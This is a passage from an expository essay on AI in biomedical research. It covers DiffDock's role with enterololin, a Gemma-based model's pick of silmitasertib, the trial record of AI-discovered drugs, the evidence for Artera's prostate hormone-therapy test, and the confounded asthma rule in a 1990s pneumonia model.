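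In 2025 his group reported on enterololin, which kills *E. coli* and its close relatives but leaves most other gut bacteria alone. That could help people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut that *E. coli* can make worse. In *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, Catacutan, Tran and colleagues describe finding the molecule without AI, by testing 10,747 molecules on bacteria.

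The researchers used AI to find out how enterololin works. DiffDock, a program from Barzilay's laboratory, predicts how a small molecule will attach to a protein by starting with rough guesses at the molecule's position and adjusting them step by step to find the most likely fit. Within minutes it predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that bacteria need to move certain fatty proteins around the cell. The researchers then bred *E. coli* that resisted the drug, and most of the mutations were in the genes for two parts of LolCDE. Results were also consistent with the prediction when they measured gene activity and when they turned down the genes for LolCDE. MIT CSAIL reports that the work took about six months, instead of the usual 18 months to two years or more.

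DiffDock may have contributed a little less than this suggests. According to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, a 2026 review, Stokes's group had already discovered another antibiotic, abaucin, and was looking for more molecules that act on the same transport system. Catacutan and colleagues also used clues from the molecule's structure, so they may have had reason to suspect LolCDE even without DiffDock.

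Still, the result is encouraging because it shows that an opaque model can help people understand how a treatment works. DiffDock is a neural network, and nobody can trace why it predicted LolCDE. But its output was a simple claim about a mechanism, which people could understand and test in three ways.

Enterololin is still far from being used in patients. In the mouse experiments, researchers gave it with a second drug, SPR741, which makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to get through. Stokes's company, Stoked Bio, has licensed enterololin and hopes to begin human trials within a few years.

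### How silmitasertib was chosen

Almost all cells in the body carry the same genes but use them to different degrees. When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it, and laboratories can count the copies in a single cell. Google and Yale built Cell2Sentence-Scale, a model that works on these counts after converting them into text. *Teaching machines the language of biology* (van Dijk and Perozzi, 2025) introduced an earlier version.

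To convert a cell into a "sentence", a program ranks the cell's genes from most to least active and writes their names in that order. If a cell has 90 RNA copies of the gene ACTB, 40 of B2M and 12 of HLA-A, its sentence would begin "ACTB B2M HLA-A". The sentence omits the exact counts but still shows a change in a gene's activity if the gene moves up or down the list. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* describes the same idea in other models, which treat genes as words so that they can use methods designed for language.

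This lets an ordinary language model learn from both cells and writing about cells. Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), a team from Google and Yale, started with Gemma, Google's family of openly available language models. In *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, they trained the models on more than a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of gene data, biology texts and descriptions of samples. The largest version has 27 billion weights and can predict how a drug would change the activity of a cell's genes.

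The researchers used it to look for drugs that might help the immune system notice tumours. In a process called antigen presentation, cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, held by molecules called MHC-I. Immune cells inspect these fragments for signs of disease, but many tumours display too few for the immune system to react. Interferon, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, makes cells display more, but some tumours contain too little interferon to have this effect.

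So the team wanted a drug that would boost antigen presentation only where a little interferon was already present. As Azizi and Perozzi (2025) describe in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, they gave the model data from patients' tumours, which included immune cells and low levels of interferon, and data from cancer cells grown alone in a laboratory. They simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in both settings and looked for those that would increase antigen presentation only in the first. Between 10% and 30% of the drugs the model picked already had some support in the scientific literature, and the rest were unexpected.

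Silmitasertib stood out because the model predicted a strong effect in the patient samples and almost none in the isolated cells. The drug blocks CK2, an enzyme involved in many of the cell's activities. Biologists already knew that CK2 influences the immune system, but Azizi and Perozzi write that nobody had reported that silmitasertib increases antigen presentation.

The researchers tested the prediction in human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. The two together increased antigen presentation by roughly 50%.

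That is good evidence that the two substances interact in these cells, but much weaker evidence for a treatment. Azizi and Perozzi don't say whether the 50% is relative to untreated cells or to cells given interferon alone; the second would be more impressive. They also give laboratory results for only one of the drugs that the model picked, so we can't tell how often the model is right. For halicin, by contrast, the published results show that 51 of 99 picks worked. And even if tumour cells display more fragments, immune cells may still fail to kill them. Azizi and Perozzi call the result an early first step. When they announced it, teams at Yale were starting to investigate the mechanism and test other predictions.

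It is also hard to say how much of the idea came from the model. The researchers had already thought of a drug that would work only alongside interferon, and they designed the two settings to find one. The model then picked a good candidate from a list of 4,000. Azizi and Perozzi report that their smaller models couldn't do this, so it was a real achievement, but a biologist who knew about CK2 and interferon might have thought of the same combination.

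### Ten billion combinations

Silmitasertib affected antigen presentation only in combination with interferon, and combinations are where the number of possible treatments gets out of hand. The formula that gave 190 pairs for 20 drugs gives, for 4,000 drugs:

4,000 × 3,999 ÷ 2 = 7,998,000

That is about 8 million pairs. To make a triple, add any of the other 3,998 drugs to a pair. This counts each triple three times, because each contains three pairs, so the total is:

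7,998,000 × 3,998 ÷ 3 = 10,658,668,000

or about 10.7 billion triples. If a laboratory could test 10,000 combinations a day, the pairs would take just over two years and the triples about 2,900 years. Trying every drug at three different doses would multiply the number of pairs by 9 and the number of triples by 27. A computer is much faster. Stokes and colleagues scored molecules at a rate of nearly 27 million a day, and a model that scored triples at that speed would finish in about thirteen months.

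We can't tell from the number of combinations in that list how many of them work, or whether any are cancer treatments that no human could ever infer. People also don't need to go through the list one by one. A researcher who knows that a tumour depends on two growth signals can try drugs that block those two and ignore almost everything else. And if the effects of drugs simply added up, 4,000 tests of single drugs would be enough to predict every combination. The long search is needed only for interactions that nobody can predict from the effects of each drug alone.

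How common such interactions are in cancer is an empirical question, and one successful prediction about silmitasertib can't settle it.

A fast model would also produce many false leads. Suppose that 10,000 of the 10.7 billion triples are useful, and that a model finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Even this extraordinarily good model would flag about 10.7 million useless triples, so only about one in a thousand of its suggestions would be useful. Someone would have to find those by experiment.

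Drug developers already have more candidates than they can easily handle. The number of early-stage cancer drug programmes, each covering one drug for one disease, rose from 3,720 in 2015 to 11,115 in 2024, according to a count cited in The Cancer Letter's editorial *The defining question of the next decade* (2026). The editorial is mainly about who decides which candidates go forward, and why. A model that proposed thousands more would make that decision harder unless it also ranked them well.

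### Hard to find and hard to understand

A search can be too long for people even if the answer is easy to understand. Silmitasertib seems to be an example so far. Someone had to pick it from thousands of drugs, but the idea that it strengthens the effect of interferon is ordinary, even if the steps between the drug and that effect are still unknown.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that some results might be beyond human understanding as well. Ratti (2026) sets out Humphreys's reasons in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In most scientific models, each part stands for something in the world, such as a gene or a chemical. In a neural network, many units represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. Some of those features may be real aspects of nature that match no human concept. Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado wondered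 whether people could ever know what some of them are.

Ratti accepts much of this but thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about what follows. He uses the example of cancer genomics, the study of the genes involved in cancer. Models tend to predict better when they use more features, but this also makes them harder to turn into a mechanistic explanation that people can follow. Ratti and a colleague, López-Rubio, argue that the best models can't be turned into one.

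But biologists also have other goals, such as sorting tumours into types. For that, they can check the model's groups against laboratory and clinical measurements without knowing what happens inside the model. Ratti concludes that how much opacity weakens scientists' control over their work depends on their goal. By control he means that they can check whether a tool meets the standards of their field and trace how it produces its results. Scientists who want an explanation lose some control when they use an opaque model, but those who want a reliable classification may lose very little.

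The researchers who found halicin were looking for molecules that kill bacteria. They could test whether a molecule stopped *E. coli* from growing in a dish without understanding the network that picked it. A chemist who wants a version of halicin that the body absorbs better would benefit from knowing which parts of the molecule kill bacteria, but can't learn this from the network's score.

Ratti also warns that if models are good at prediction and bad at explanation, biologists who depend on them may start to care more about prediction and less about mechanisms. The enterololin study suggests that this isn't inevitable, since the researchers used a model because they wanted a mechanism. But a laboratory with a hundred promising molecules and a limited budget might well decide to put off looking for explanations, and this is how Zittrain's intellectual debt builds up.

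Some treatments may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Five drugs might, for example, each have a weak effect on a tumour but together stop it growing through small changes in several hundred genes. Nothing in biology rules this out, and some researchers suspect that lithium works in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Neither halicin nor silmitasertib is an example. If every patient got the same five drugs at the same doses, an ordinary randomised trial could still show whether the mixture helped patients live longer, but a mixture designed for one person would be much harder to test.

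### How drugs found with AI have fared in trials

As of 18 November 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*. Several are close enough to approval for their results to matter.

| Drug | Condition | Stage in November 2026 | Role of AI |
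|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis, a skin disease | Under FDA review, decision due in early 2027 | Machine learning and physics simulations helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 | Generative AI produced both the target and the molecule |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials | AI helped to improve an antibody |

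Zasocitinib clearly works, but it is doubtful whether AI discovered it. In two large trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, relied heavily on physics-based simulations and was targeting TYK2, a protein researchers already knew about. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". AI can help to choose the target, design the molecule or predict how it will behave, and there is no agreed rule for how much of this makes a drug "AI-discovered". Companies that want to attract investors also have a reason to use the label generously.

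Rentosertib has a better claim to it. One of the lead investigators says that nobody had previously linked its target, a protein called TNIK, to scarring. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on placebo. This result is promising, but the trial was small and short. The phase 3 trial will follow about 320 patients in China for a year, and its main results may not be available until 2029.

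Researchers know what all three drugs do in the body. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, rentosertib blocks TNIK, and GB-0895 attaches to TSLP, a protein involved in asthma. The AI drugs that have got furthest are therefore poor examples of treatments nobody can explain, and their action is better understood than lithium's.

Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions one from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that got no further than an early trial. She also reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dose. That advantage may not last into later phases, when it becomes clear whether a drug helps patients.

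Raising the phase 1 pass rate alone would only slightly increase the number of drugs that get through all three phases. AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's general figures for how many drugs pass each phase: about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2 and 25% to 30% in phase 3. At those rates, only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that start phase 1 get through phase 3. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, about 8 would. To make a large difference, models would have to get better at choosing drugs that work in patients.

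The FDA doesn't generally ask a company to justify how it found a drug. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models used in drug discovery. This is reasonable because a good trial measures what a drug does to patients, whether the idea came from a neural network or from experiments on guinea pigs.

How a company chose its candidates still affects how much a single trial proves. Suppose companies run trials of 1,000 drugs, and each trial detects 80% of the drugs that work but also passes 2.5% of those that don't. If 100 of the drugs work, there will be 80 true successes and about 22 false ones. If only 10 work, as could happen if companies tested many poorly chosen candidates, there will be 8 true successes and about 25 false ones, so most of the drugs that passed would be useless. Repeating the trial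 for every drug that passed in the second case would leave about 6 true successes and, on average, fewer than one false one. A second trial can therefore make up for a poor method of choosing candidates, even if nobody can explain the method.

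## The prostate cancer test that advises on hormone therapy

Artera's prostate test already affects patients' treatment, unlike the models that picked out halicin and silmitasertib. The test concerns drugs that doctors have used for decades and understand well, and some men are giving them up partly because of a label that nobody can explain.

### What hormone therapy adds to radiotherapy

Most men whose prostate cancer hasn't spread will never see it spread, even if they have radiotherapy alone. Hormone therapy lowers the remaining risk. The randomised trial on which Spratt and colleagues tested their model, RTOG 9408, enrolled men in North America between 1994 and 2001. Among the men whose slides the researchers had, the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body after 15 years in an estimated 9.8% without the drugs and 5.9% with them. The number of men doctors must treat to prevent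 one case is therefore:

100 ÷ (9.8 − 5.9) ≈ 26

Of those 26 men, 23 or 24 would not have developed distant tumours even without the drugs, one or two develop them despite the drugs, and one benefits. All 26 risk hot flashes, lost libido and weaker bones. Some may be worse off with treatment. Wegener and colleagues mention a smaller trial in which men who already had other moderate or severe illnesses did not seem to benefit, and may have died of heart disease more often.

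Doctors mostly use risk groups to decide whether to prescribe hormone therapy. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres that publishes guidelines, sorts tumours by how far they extend, the level of a protein called PSA in the blood, and the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade for how abnormal the tissue looks. Guidelines typically recommend the drugs for men in the "unfavourable" part of the intermediate-risk group.

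### Prognostic and predictive biomarkers

An NCCN risk group is a prognostic biomarker, which helps doctors forecast how a patient will fare, whereas a predictive biomarker helps them forecast whether a given treatment will help.

Suppose a test sorts men into a group with a 20% risk of their cancer spreading and a group with a 4% risk, and hormone therapy halves the risk in both. The test is purely prognostic, because the drugs reduce risk by the same proportion in each group. It could still guide treatment, since the drugs would help 10 in every 100 men in the high-risk group and only 2 in every 100 in the other. Now suppose a different test sorts men into two groups that both have a 10% risk, and the drugs halve the risk in one group and do nothing in the other. That test is purely predictive. A man could use its result to decide whether to take the drugs, but not to judge his risk without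 them.

Researchers can show that a test is prognostic by following patients and recording their outcomes. To show that it is predictive, they have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group defined by the test result, and confounding can distort these comparisons if doctors chose who got the treatment. Spratt and colleagues write that researchers should almost always make them within a randomised trial. They also write that no earlier biomarker had been shown in this way to be predictive for hormone therapy with radiotherapy.

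Artera's report gives results from two models. The prognostic model estimates a man's risk of distant spread within ten years, and the predictive model indicates whether a short course of hormone therapy is likely to help him.

### How the test turns a biopsy into a label

*Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how the image network was trained in an earlier, purely prognostic version of the software. A program makes altered copies of each small square of tissue, and the network is trained to tell whether two copies came from the same square. It can only do this well if the numbers it computes for each square capture what distinguishes that square from others. Training therefore produces a useful description of tissue without anyone labelling the squares as cancerous or healthy. The 128 numbers that represent a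 patient are averages over all his squares, so they don't record where on the slide anything was.

Spratt and colleagues trained the second stage of the predictive model, which adds the clinical facts, on 2,024 men. This stage produces a score, called delta, that is meant to be high for men who gain a lot from the drugs and low for men who gain little. They set the cutoff at the 67th percentile, so about a third of these men counted as positive. This cutoff gave the largest difference in benefit between the two groups in data set aside for tuning, and it left groups of a practical size. A man's label doesn't show how close his score was to the cutoff.

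The training data had an obvious weakness because none of these 2,024 men had been in a trial that compared having the drugs with not having them. The untreated men came from RTOG 0126, a trial of different radiotherapy doses, and the treated men came from RTOG 9910, which compared a shorter course of the drugs with a longer one. If the two trials differed in anything else that affects outcomes, training could have built that difference into the model as if it were an effect of the drugs.

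The case for the test rests on RTOG 9408, a trial that assigned the drugs at random. A rule that came only from confounding would probably have failed in that trial. This objection would be serious if the case rested on the training data instead.

### What the image features might be

People know a little about what the image network responds to. Esteva and colleagues sorted about ten million squares of tissue into 25 clusters, grouping squares to which the network had given similar numbers. They then asked a pathologist to look at the 20 most typical squares in each cluster and describe any trends. So a specialist can put at least some of the network's numbers into words. But the exercise doesn't show which clusters raise or lower a man's score, and Esteva and colleagues left that for future work.

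Spratt and colleagues report that tissue features, counting both the Gleason score and the image, contribute more than 86% of the predictive model's output. A pathologist can explain a Gleason score, but the label doesn't seem to depend mostly on it. In RTOG 9408, 24% of the men with a positive label had a Gleason score of 7, compared with 30% of those with a negative label, and the two groups had similar PSA levels and tumour stages. A doctor who knew a man's Gleason score, PSA level and tumour stage would therefore have little idea which label he would get.

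Pathologists have learned more about some other models, including one described in the review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* that predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. When pathologists examined the model's typical features, they found that some came from stroma, the supporting tissue around the glands, in areas without cancer. Pathologists don't normally assess this tissue. Artera's model may use something similar, but that is only a guess.

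### Testing the label on a randomised trial

The men from RTOG 9408 had a median follow-up of 14.9 years. The table repeats Spratt and colleagues' 15-year estimates for distant spread and adds their 15-year estimates for death. A death is counted only if the man's cancer had spread.

| | Positive label (543 men) | Negative label (1,051 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant spread, radiotherapy alone | 14.4% | 7.4% |
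| Distant spread, with hormone therapy | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Hazard ratio for spread (95% confidence interval) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |
| Death, radiotherapy alone | 12.7% | 6.5% |
| Death, with hormone therapy | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.57) | 0.74 (0.45 to 1.22) |

It's tempting to reason that the drugs had a statistically significant effect on spread in one group and not in the other, so the label must predict benefit. That doesn't follow. Even if a drug works equally well in two groups, chance can easily produce a significant result in one and miss it in the other. Researchers therefore use an interaction test, which checks directly whether the effect of the treatment differs between the groups. For hazard ratios, this means dividing one by the other:

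0.34 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.37

If the label had nothing to do with benefit, the result should be close to 1. The published confidence intervals imply a plausible range of about 0.18 to 0.78, so the drugs probably work better in men with a positive label, but how much better is very uncertain. Spratt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 for the interaction, which means that if the label were irrelevant, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one trial in a hundred.

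The label was also prognostic, at least in the half of the trial that had radiotherapy alone, where cancer spread at nearly twice the rate in men with a positive label as in men with a negative one. Among men who had the drugs, those with a positive label did no worse than the others and possibly better. This pattern would make sense if a positive label picked out tumours that depend heavily on testosterone, but the trial can't show whether that is the reason.

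This evidence doesn't depend on knowing how the model works. If someone had sorted the men by the first letter of their surnames, the drugs would have worked about equally well in both groups, and 19 times out of 20 the interaction test would have found nothing significant. A useless neural network would usually fail the test too. This is the kind of evidence London means when he argues that testing can justify a treatment without a theory.

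An explanation would still help people decide how much to believe a single good result, because one useless rule in a hundred would reach a p-value of 0.01 by luck. If biologists knew that the model was measuring, say, how strongly tumour cells respond to testosterone, they would have had reason to expect the result, and it would be less likely to be luck. Without that knowledge, they need more trials to be as confident.

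Spratt and colleagues did not find that the label predicts whose lives the drugs will extend. The interaction p-values were 0.23 for overall survival and 0.31 for survival without distant spread. The researchers point out that 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer, which would hide even a large effect on cancer deaths. That is a fair defence of the model, but a man in his seventies may also want to know that he will probably die of something else, whichever treatment he chooses.

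### Longer courses and abiraterone

Men with high-risk cancer often have hormone therapy for two years or more. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, later trained a related model to find those who could manage with less. They tested it on 1,192 men from another trial, which compared 4 months of hormone therapy with 28. Overall, the longer course reduced distant spread from 26% to 17%. According to Artera's *PCF Scientific Retreat Poster 2023* (2023), the hazard ratio was 0.55 for the 785 men with a positive result and 1.06 for the 407 with a negative one, with an interaction p-value of 0.04.

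Armstrong and colleagues conclude that about a third of such men could "safely" go without the extra 24 months. That seems too strong. The confidence interval for men with a negative result runs from 0.61 to 1.84, so the longer course might still cut their rate of spread by almost 40%.

Abiraterone is a drug that blocks testosterone production throughout the body, including in the tumour. Doctors add it to long-term hormone therapy for men whose cancer hasn't spread to distant organs but is very likely to. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 1,137 men in two randomised trials from STAMPEDE, a large British research programme. They used a prognostic score, developed to forecast risk, with an existing cut-off at the 75th percentile. The outcome was metastasis-free survival, the share of men still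 alive with no distant spread.

| Score | Men | Five-year metastasis-free survival without abiraterone | With abiraterone | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 268 | 62% | 81% | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.70) |
| All others | 869 | 82% | 84% | 0.83 (0.63 to 1.09) |

The number of men doctors must treat to prevent one case of spread or death within five years is:

High score: 100 ÷ (81 − 62) ≈ 5

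All others: 100 ÷ (84 − 82) = 50

Part of this gap arises simply because men with high scores had more to lose. Suppose abiraterone had the same hazard ratio, say 0.7, in everyone. Survival with the drug is then roughly survival without it, raised to the power of the hazard ratio:

High score: 0.62^0.7 ≈ 0.72

All others: 0.82^0.7 ≈ 0.87

That is a gain of about 10 percentage points in one group and 5 in the other, so doctors would have to treat about 10 men in the first group, or 20 in the second, for one to benefit. The real figures are much further apart, which suggests that abiraterone also reduces risk by a larger proportion in men with high scores. The interaction test supports this, with a p-value of 0.02.

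In 1,000 men like these, about 236 would have high scores. Giving abiraterone to all 1,000 would prevent about 60 cases of spread or death within five years, and giving it only to the 236 would prevent about 45. Using the test would spare 764 men an expensive drug with side effects, but about 15 more cases would occur. Some men would accept that and others would not, and they would still have to make that choice if the score could be explained.

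The figure of 50 is also uncertain. At the favourable end of the confidence interval, doctors would need to treat only about 16 men with lower scores to prevent one case. At the other end, abiraterone would not help these men.

### Weak points in the trial evidence

All three analyses are post hoc, meaning researchers planned them after the trials had begun or finished, using slides and records from studies with another purpose. The usual risk is that researchers try many ways of dividing up the patients and report the one that works. Spratt and colleagues avoided most of this risk by fixing their model first. But several of them had worked on the 2022 prognostic models, whose training data included men from RTOG 9408, so they may already have known a good deal about that trial when they designed the new model.

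Artera has a large stake in the results. It helped to pay for the 2023 study, and its employees co-wrote all three analyses. Spratt and colleagues say that they handed the finished model to "independent biostatisticians" for validation. Both statisticians list Artera as their affiliation, so they were not independent of the company, though they may have been independent of the people who built the model. These ties don't mean the results are wrong, especially since Artera had no part in deciding which men got the drugs. Still, confirmation by people with nothing to gain would be stronger evidence than another study with ties to the company.

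Radiotherapy doses have also risen. Men in RTOG 9408 received a total of 66.6 grays (the unit of absorbed radiation), while most men in a newer trial, RTOG 0815, received 79.2. Wegener and colleagues suggest that higher doses may reduce the benefit of hormone therapy. Yet their summary of RTOG 0815 gives distant spread after eight years as 4.3% without the drugs and 1.0% with them, or about one case prevented for every 30 men treated. So hormone therapy still helps at modern doses, at least on average. It would be worth running the fixed model on slides from that trial to see whether men with a negative label gain nothing from the drugs.

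It is also unclear whether the model beats a simpler rule. The protocol by Wegener and colleagues includes 15-year results from RTOG 9408 for standard risk groups. Among men with unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer, the rate of distant spread was 24% without the drugs and 10% with them. In the favourable group, it was 5% without the drugs and 8% with them. On these figures, a classification that any doctor can understand was at least as good as the neural network at identifying the men who benefit.

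These figures come from a summary table without confidence intervals, so they can't settle the matter. Spratt and colleagues cite evidence that the NCCN's broader risk groups don't predict who benefits from the drugs. But they say they lacked some of the biopsy details needed to test other classifications on their data. This gap matters because the strongest objection to an opaque model is that a readable one might work just as well.

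The test and the ordinary classification would often give a man different advice. In the Australian trial of the test, 15% of men with unfavourable cancer and 14% of men with favourable cancer had a positive label. If the ordinary classification is right about who benefits, many men with unfavourable cancer and a negative label are giving up useful hormone therapy.

### What men and doctors did with the results

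That Australian trial, ASTuTE, is following what happens when doctors use the test. Wegener and colleagues describe the first 200 of a planned 800 men, at 28 centres. Each doctor and patient discussed hormone therapy, separately wrote down whether they favoured it, and then agreed on a decision. They repeated these steps when the test result arrived.

The agreed decision changed for 55 men, or 27.5%. Of the 74 men who had initially agreed to hormone therapy, 52 dropped it, while only 3 of the other 126 took it up. Beforehand, doctors favoured the drugs in 92 cases and patients in 59. Afterwards the numbers were 30 and 24, so the test also brought doctors and patients closer together.

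The men did not always follow the test result. Of the 30 with a positive result, 17 did not take the drugs, including 3 who had been planning to. Of the 170 with a negative result, 12 took them.

The prognostic part of the report helps explain the choices of the 17. Among men with a positive label and a ten-year risk of distant spread below 3%, 12 out of 13 decided against the drugs. Among those with a risk between 3% and 10%, 12 out of 17 took them. The men who declined had a median risk of 2.5%. If the drugs cut that risk by about two-thirds, as in RTOG 9408, doctors would have to treat about 60 such men to prevent one case of distant spread in ten years. For the men who accepted, whose median risk was 5.1%, the number would be about 30. These figures are rough because some of the men whose data were used to estimate the risks had taken hormone therapy. A man can reasonably decide that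 the drugs aren't worth taking even if he believes they would work on his tumour.

It is harder to say how many of the changes the test caused, because ASTuTE has no control group of men who went through the same discussions without getting a result. Some of the 52 might have dropped the drugs after any second conversation, particularly since patients had been less keen than their doctors from the start. Wegener and colleagues accept that the novelty of the trial may have influenced doctors, and that a test with 85% negative results pushes decisions in one direction. They also lacked full information about the men's other illnesses, which often affect this choice. Because everyone saw the risk estimate and the label together, nobody can separate their effects. The unexplained label may have mattered less than learning that the risk was only 2% or 3%.

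Researchers could fix much of this by giving half the men their results straight away and the other half only after a second discussion. That would show how much the test changes decisions, but not whether the new decisions are better, which is much harder to measure. At the risks in this trial, only about 20 of the full 800 men would be expected to develop distant tumours within ten years, far too few to show whether dropping the drugs had harmed anyone.

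Artera's US registry enrolled its first patient in August 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026). The registry will record what happens to men who have the test as part of their normal care. Because doctors and patients will decide who gets the drugs, it will be open to the confounding that RTOG 9408 avoided by assigning the drugs at random.

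### Regulators, guidelines and the Decipher test

The American regulator, the FDA (2025), has authorised Artera's software to estimate the ten-year risk of distant spread and death from prostate cancer, but not to predict who will benefit from hormone therapy. Unlike the test in the Australian trial, the authorised version uses only the image. If a laboratory enters a man's age or PSA, the software prints them on the report but leaves them out of the calculation.

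The label about hormone therapy comes from the full test, which Artera sells in the United States as a laboratory-developed test, one that a company designs and runs in its own laboratory. The FDA has generally not reviewed such tests before they go on sale. A patient who hears that the FDA has authorised Artera's software could easily make the mistake of thinking that the authorisation covers the part that advises him on treatment.

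The FDA based its decision on 886 men from three American sites. The ten-year risk of distant spread was 28.1% in men the software rated high-risk and 3.3% in those it rated low-risk. Only 72 of the men were Black. Among men rated low-risk, the risk was 9.0% for Black men and 2.9% for everyone else. That difference could be chance, since the 9.0% comes from two cases among 36 men, according to the summary's tables, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. The same document describes 15 men with more than one suitable slide. For one of them, the risk category depended on which slide the software analysed. The FDA's answer is to run all the suitable slides and report the highest category, which is cautious but doesn't explain why the results differed.

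The FDA's conditions for this kind of software include independent patient data, evidence that results are reproducible, and a description of when the software may fail. None of these conditions requires an explanation of how the software reaches a score. The agency can likewise approve a drug without knowing its mechanism.

Doctors' guidelines are cautious too. Wegener and colleagues say that the NCCN lists the test as an option for assessing risk, and that in Australia it is still under investigation and not part of standard care. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* (Noro, Utsumi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Society of Clinical Oncology supports using molecular biomarkers in localised prostate cancer only in selected cases where the result could change treatment. By that standard, a man who would refuse hormone therapy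 regardless of the result has little reason to ask for the test.

Some doctors use Decipher instead, a test that measures the activity of 22 genes in the tumour. It uses up some of the biopsy and needs more laboratory work, whereas Artera's software needs only a scan of a slide that the pathologist has already made. Decipher is easier to explain in one respect, since biologists can study the genes it measures, but knowing which genes those are doesn't show that the result predicts who will benefit from a drug.

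Wegener and colleagues wrote in their 2025 protocol that Decipher, which measures 22 named genes, improves forecasts but that nobody had validated it in prospective randomised trials. This criticism partly applies to Artera's test too, because RTOG 9408 ended long before the software existed. But Spratt and colleagues used randomised patients to check whether their label predicts benefit from hormone therapy, and they wrote in 2023 that no gene test had passed such a check. On that question, Artera's model had better evidence than Decipher, although nobody can explain how the model works.

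## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Spratt and colleagues could test the prostate label on men whose treatment had been assigned at random. Most medical prediction models are built from ordinary hospital records of patients whose doctors chose their treatment. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh used such records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of their programs produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The rule was true of the patients in the records, but a hospital that acted on it would have put people with asthma in danger.

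### The pneumonia project

Hospital care for pneumonia cost roughly 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, and Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to find patients who could safely stay at home. Their paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, uses the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died there. Each record held 46 facts from early in the stay, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma.

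They used 9,847 of the records to build eight kinds of model and kept the other 4,352 for testing. One model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum like Epic's first sepsis model. Another was a neural network with about 600 weights, which is tiny by today's standards. A third program generated rules, for example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level will survive. Of the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

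The story of the asthma rule comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, had worked on the original project, whose papers from 1995 and 1997 don't mention the rule. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The 2015 paper gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

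The neural network had been trained on similar records, so the researchers assumed that it had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns they didn't know of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive treatment, and the network might then rate them as low risk. The researchers couldn't read the network to find and remove such patterns, as they could with the rules. They decided not to use it on patients and chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. Logistic regression had also linked asthma to lower risk, but they could correct that by changing one number.

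### Predicting under current care and after a change

Some invented figures show how a correct prediction can lead to a terrible decision. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma get intensive care, and 5% of them die. The other 10% don't get it, and 20% of them die. The death rate in the records is then:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

If 11% of other patients die, a model that puts asthma patients' risk of death at 6.5% rates them as much safer. That is correct as long as doctors go on treating them as before. But if a hospital uses the model to send low-risk patients home, none of the asthma patients will get intensive care, and their risk will rise to about 20%. The true figure may be even higher, because the 10% who went without intensive care were probably less sick than the rest.

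A hospital deciding which patients to send home needs to know how many would die if sent home, but its records show only how many die under current care. The pneumonia models were prognostic, in the terms used for the prostate test, but the hospital needed a predictive one. Programs that learn whole treatment policies from old records have the same problem.

More records of the same kind wouldn't help. The usual test on patients kept out of training wouldn't help either, because those patients received the same care and about 6.5% of them would die too. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagines a model trained on a million patients that does extremely well on test data, and says it still isn't safe to use unless an expert can understand and edit it.

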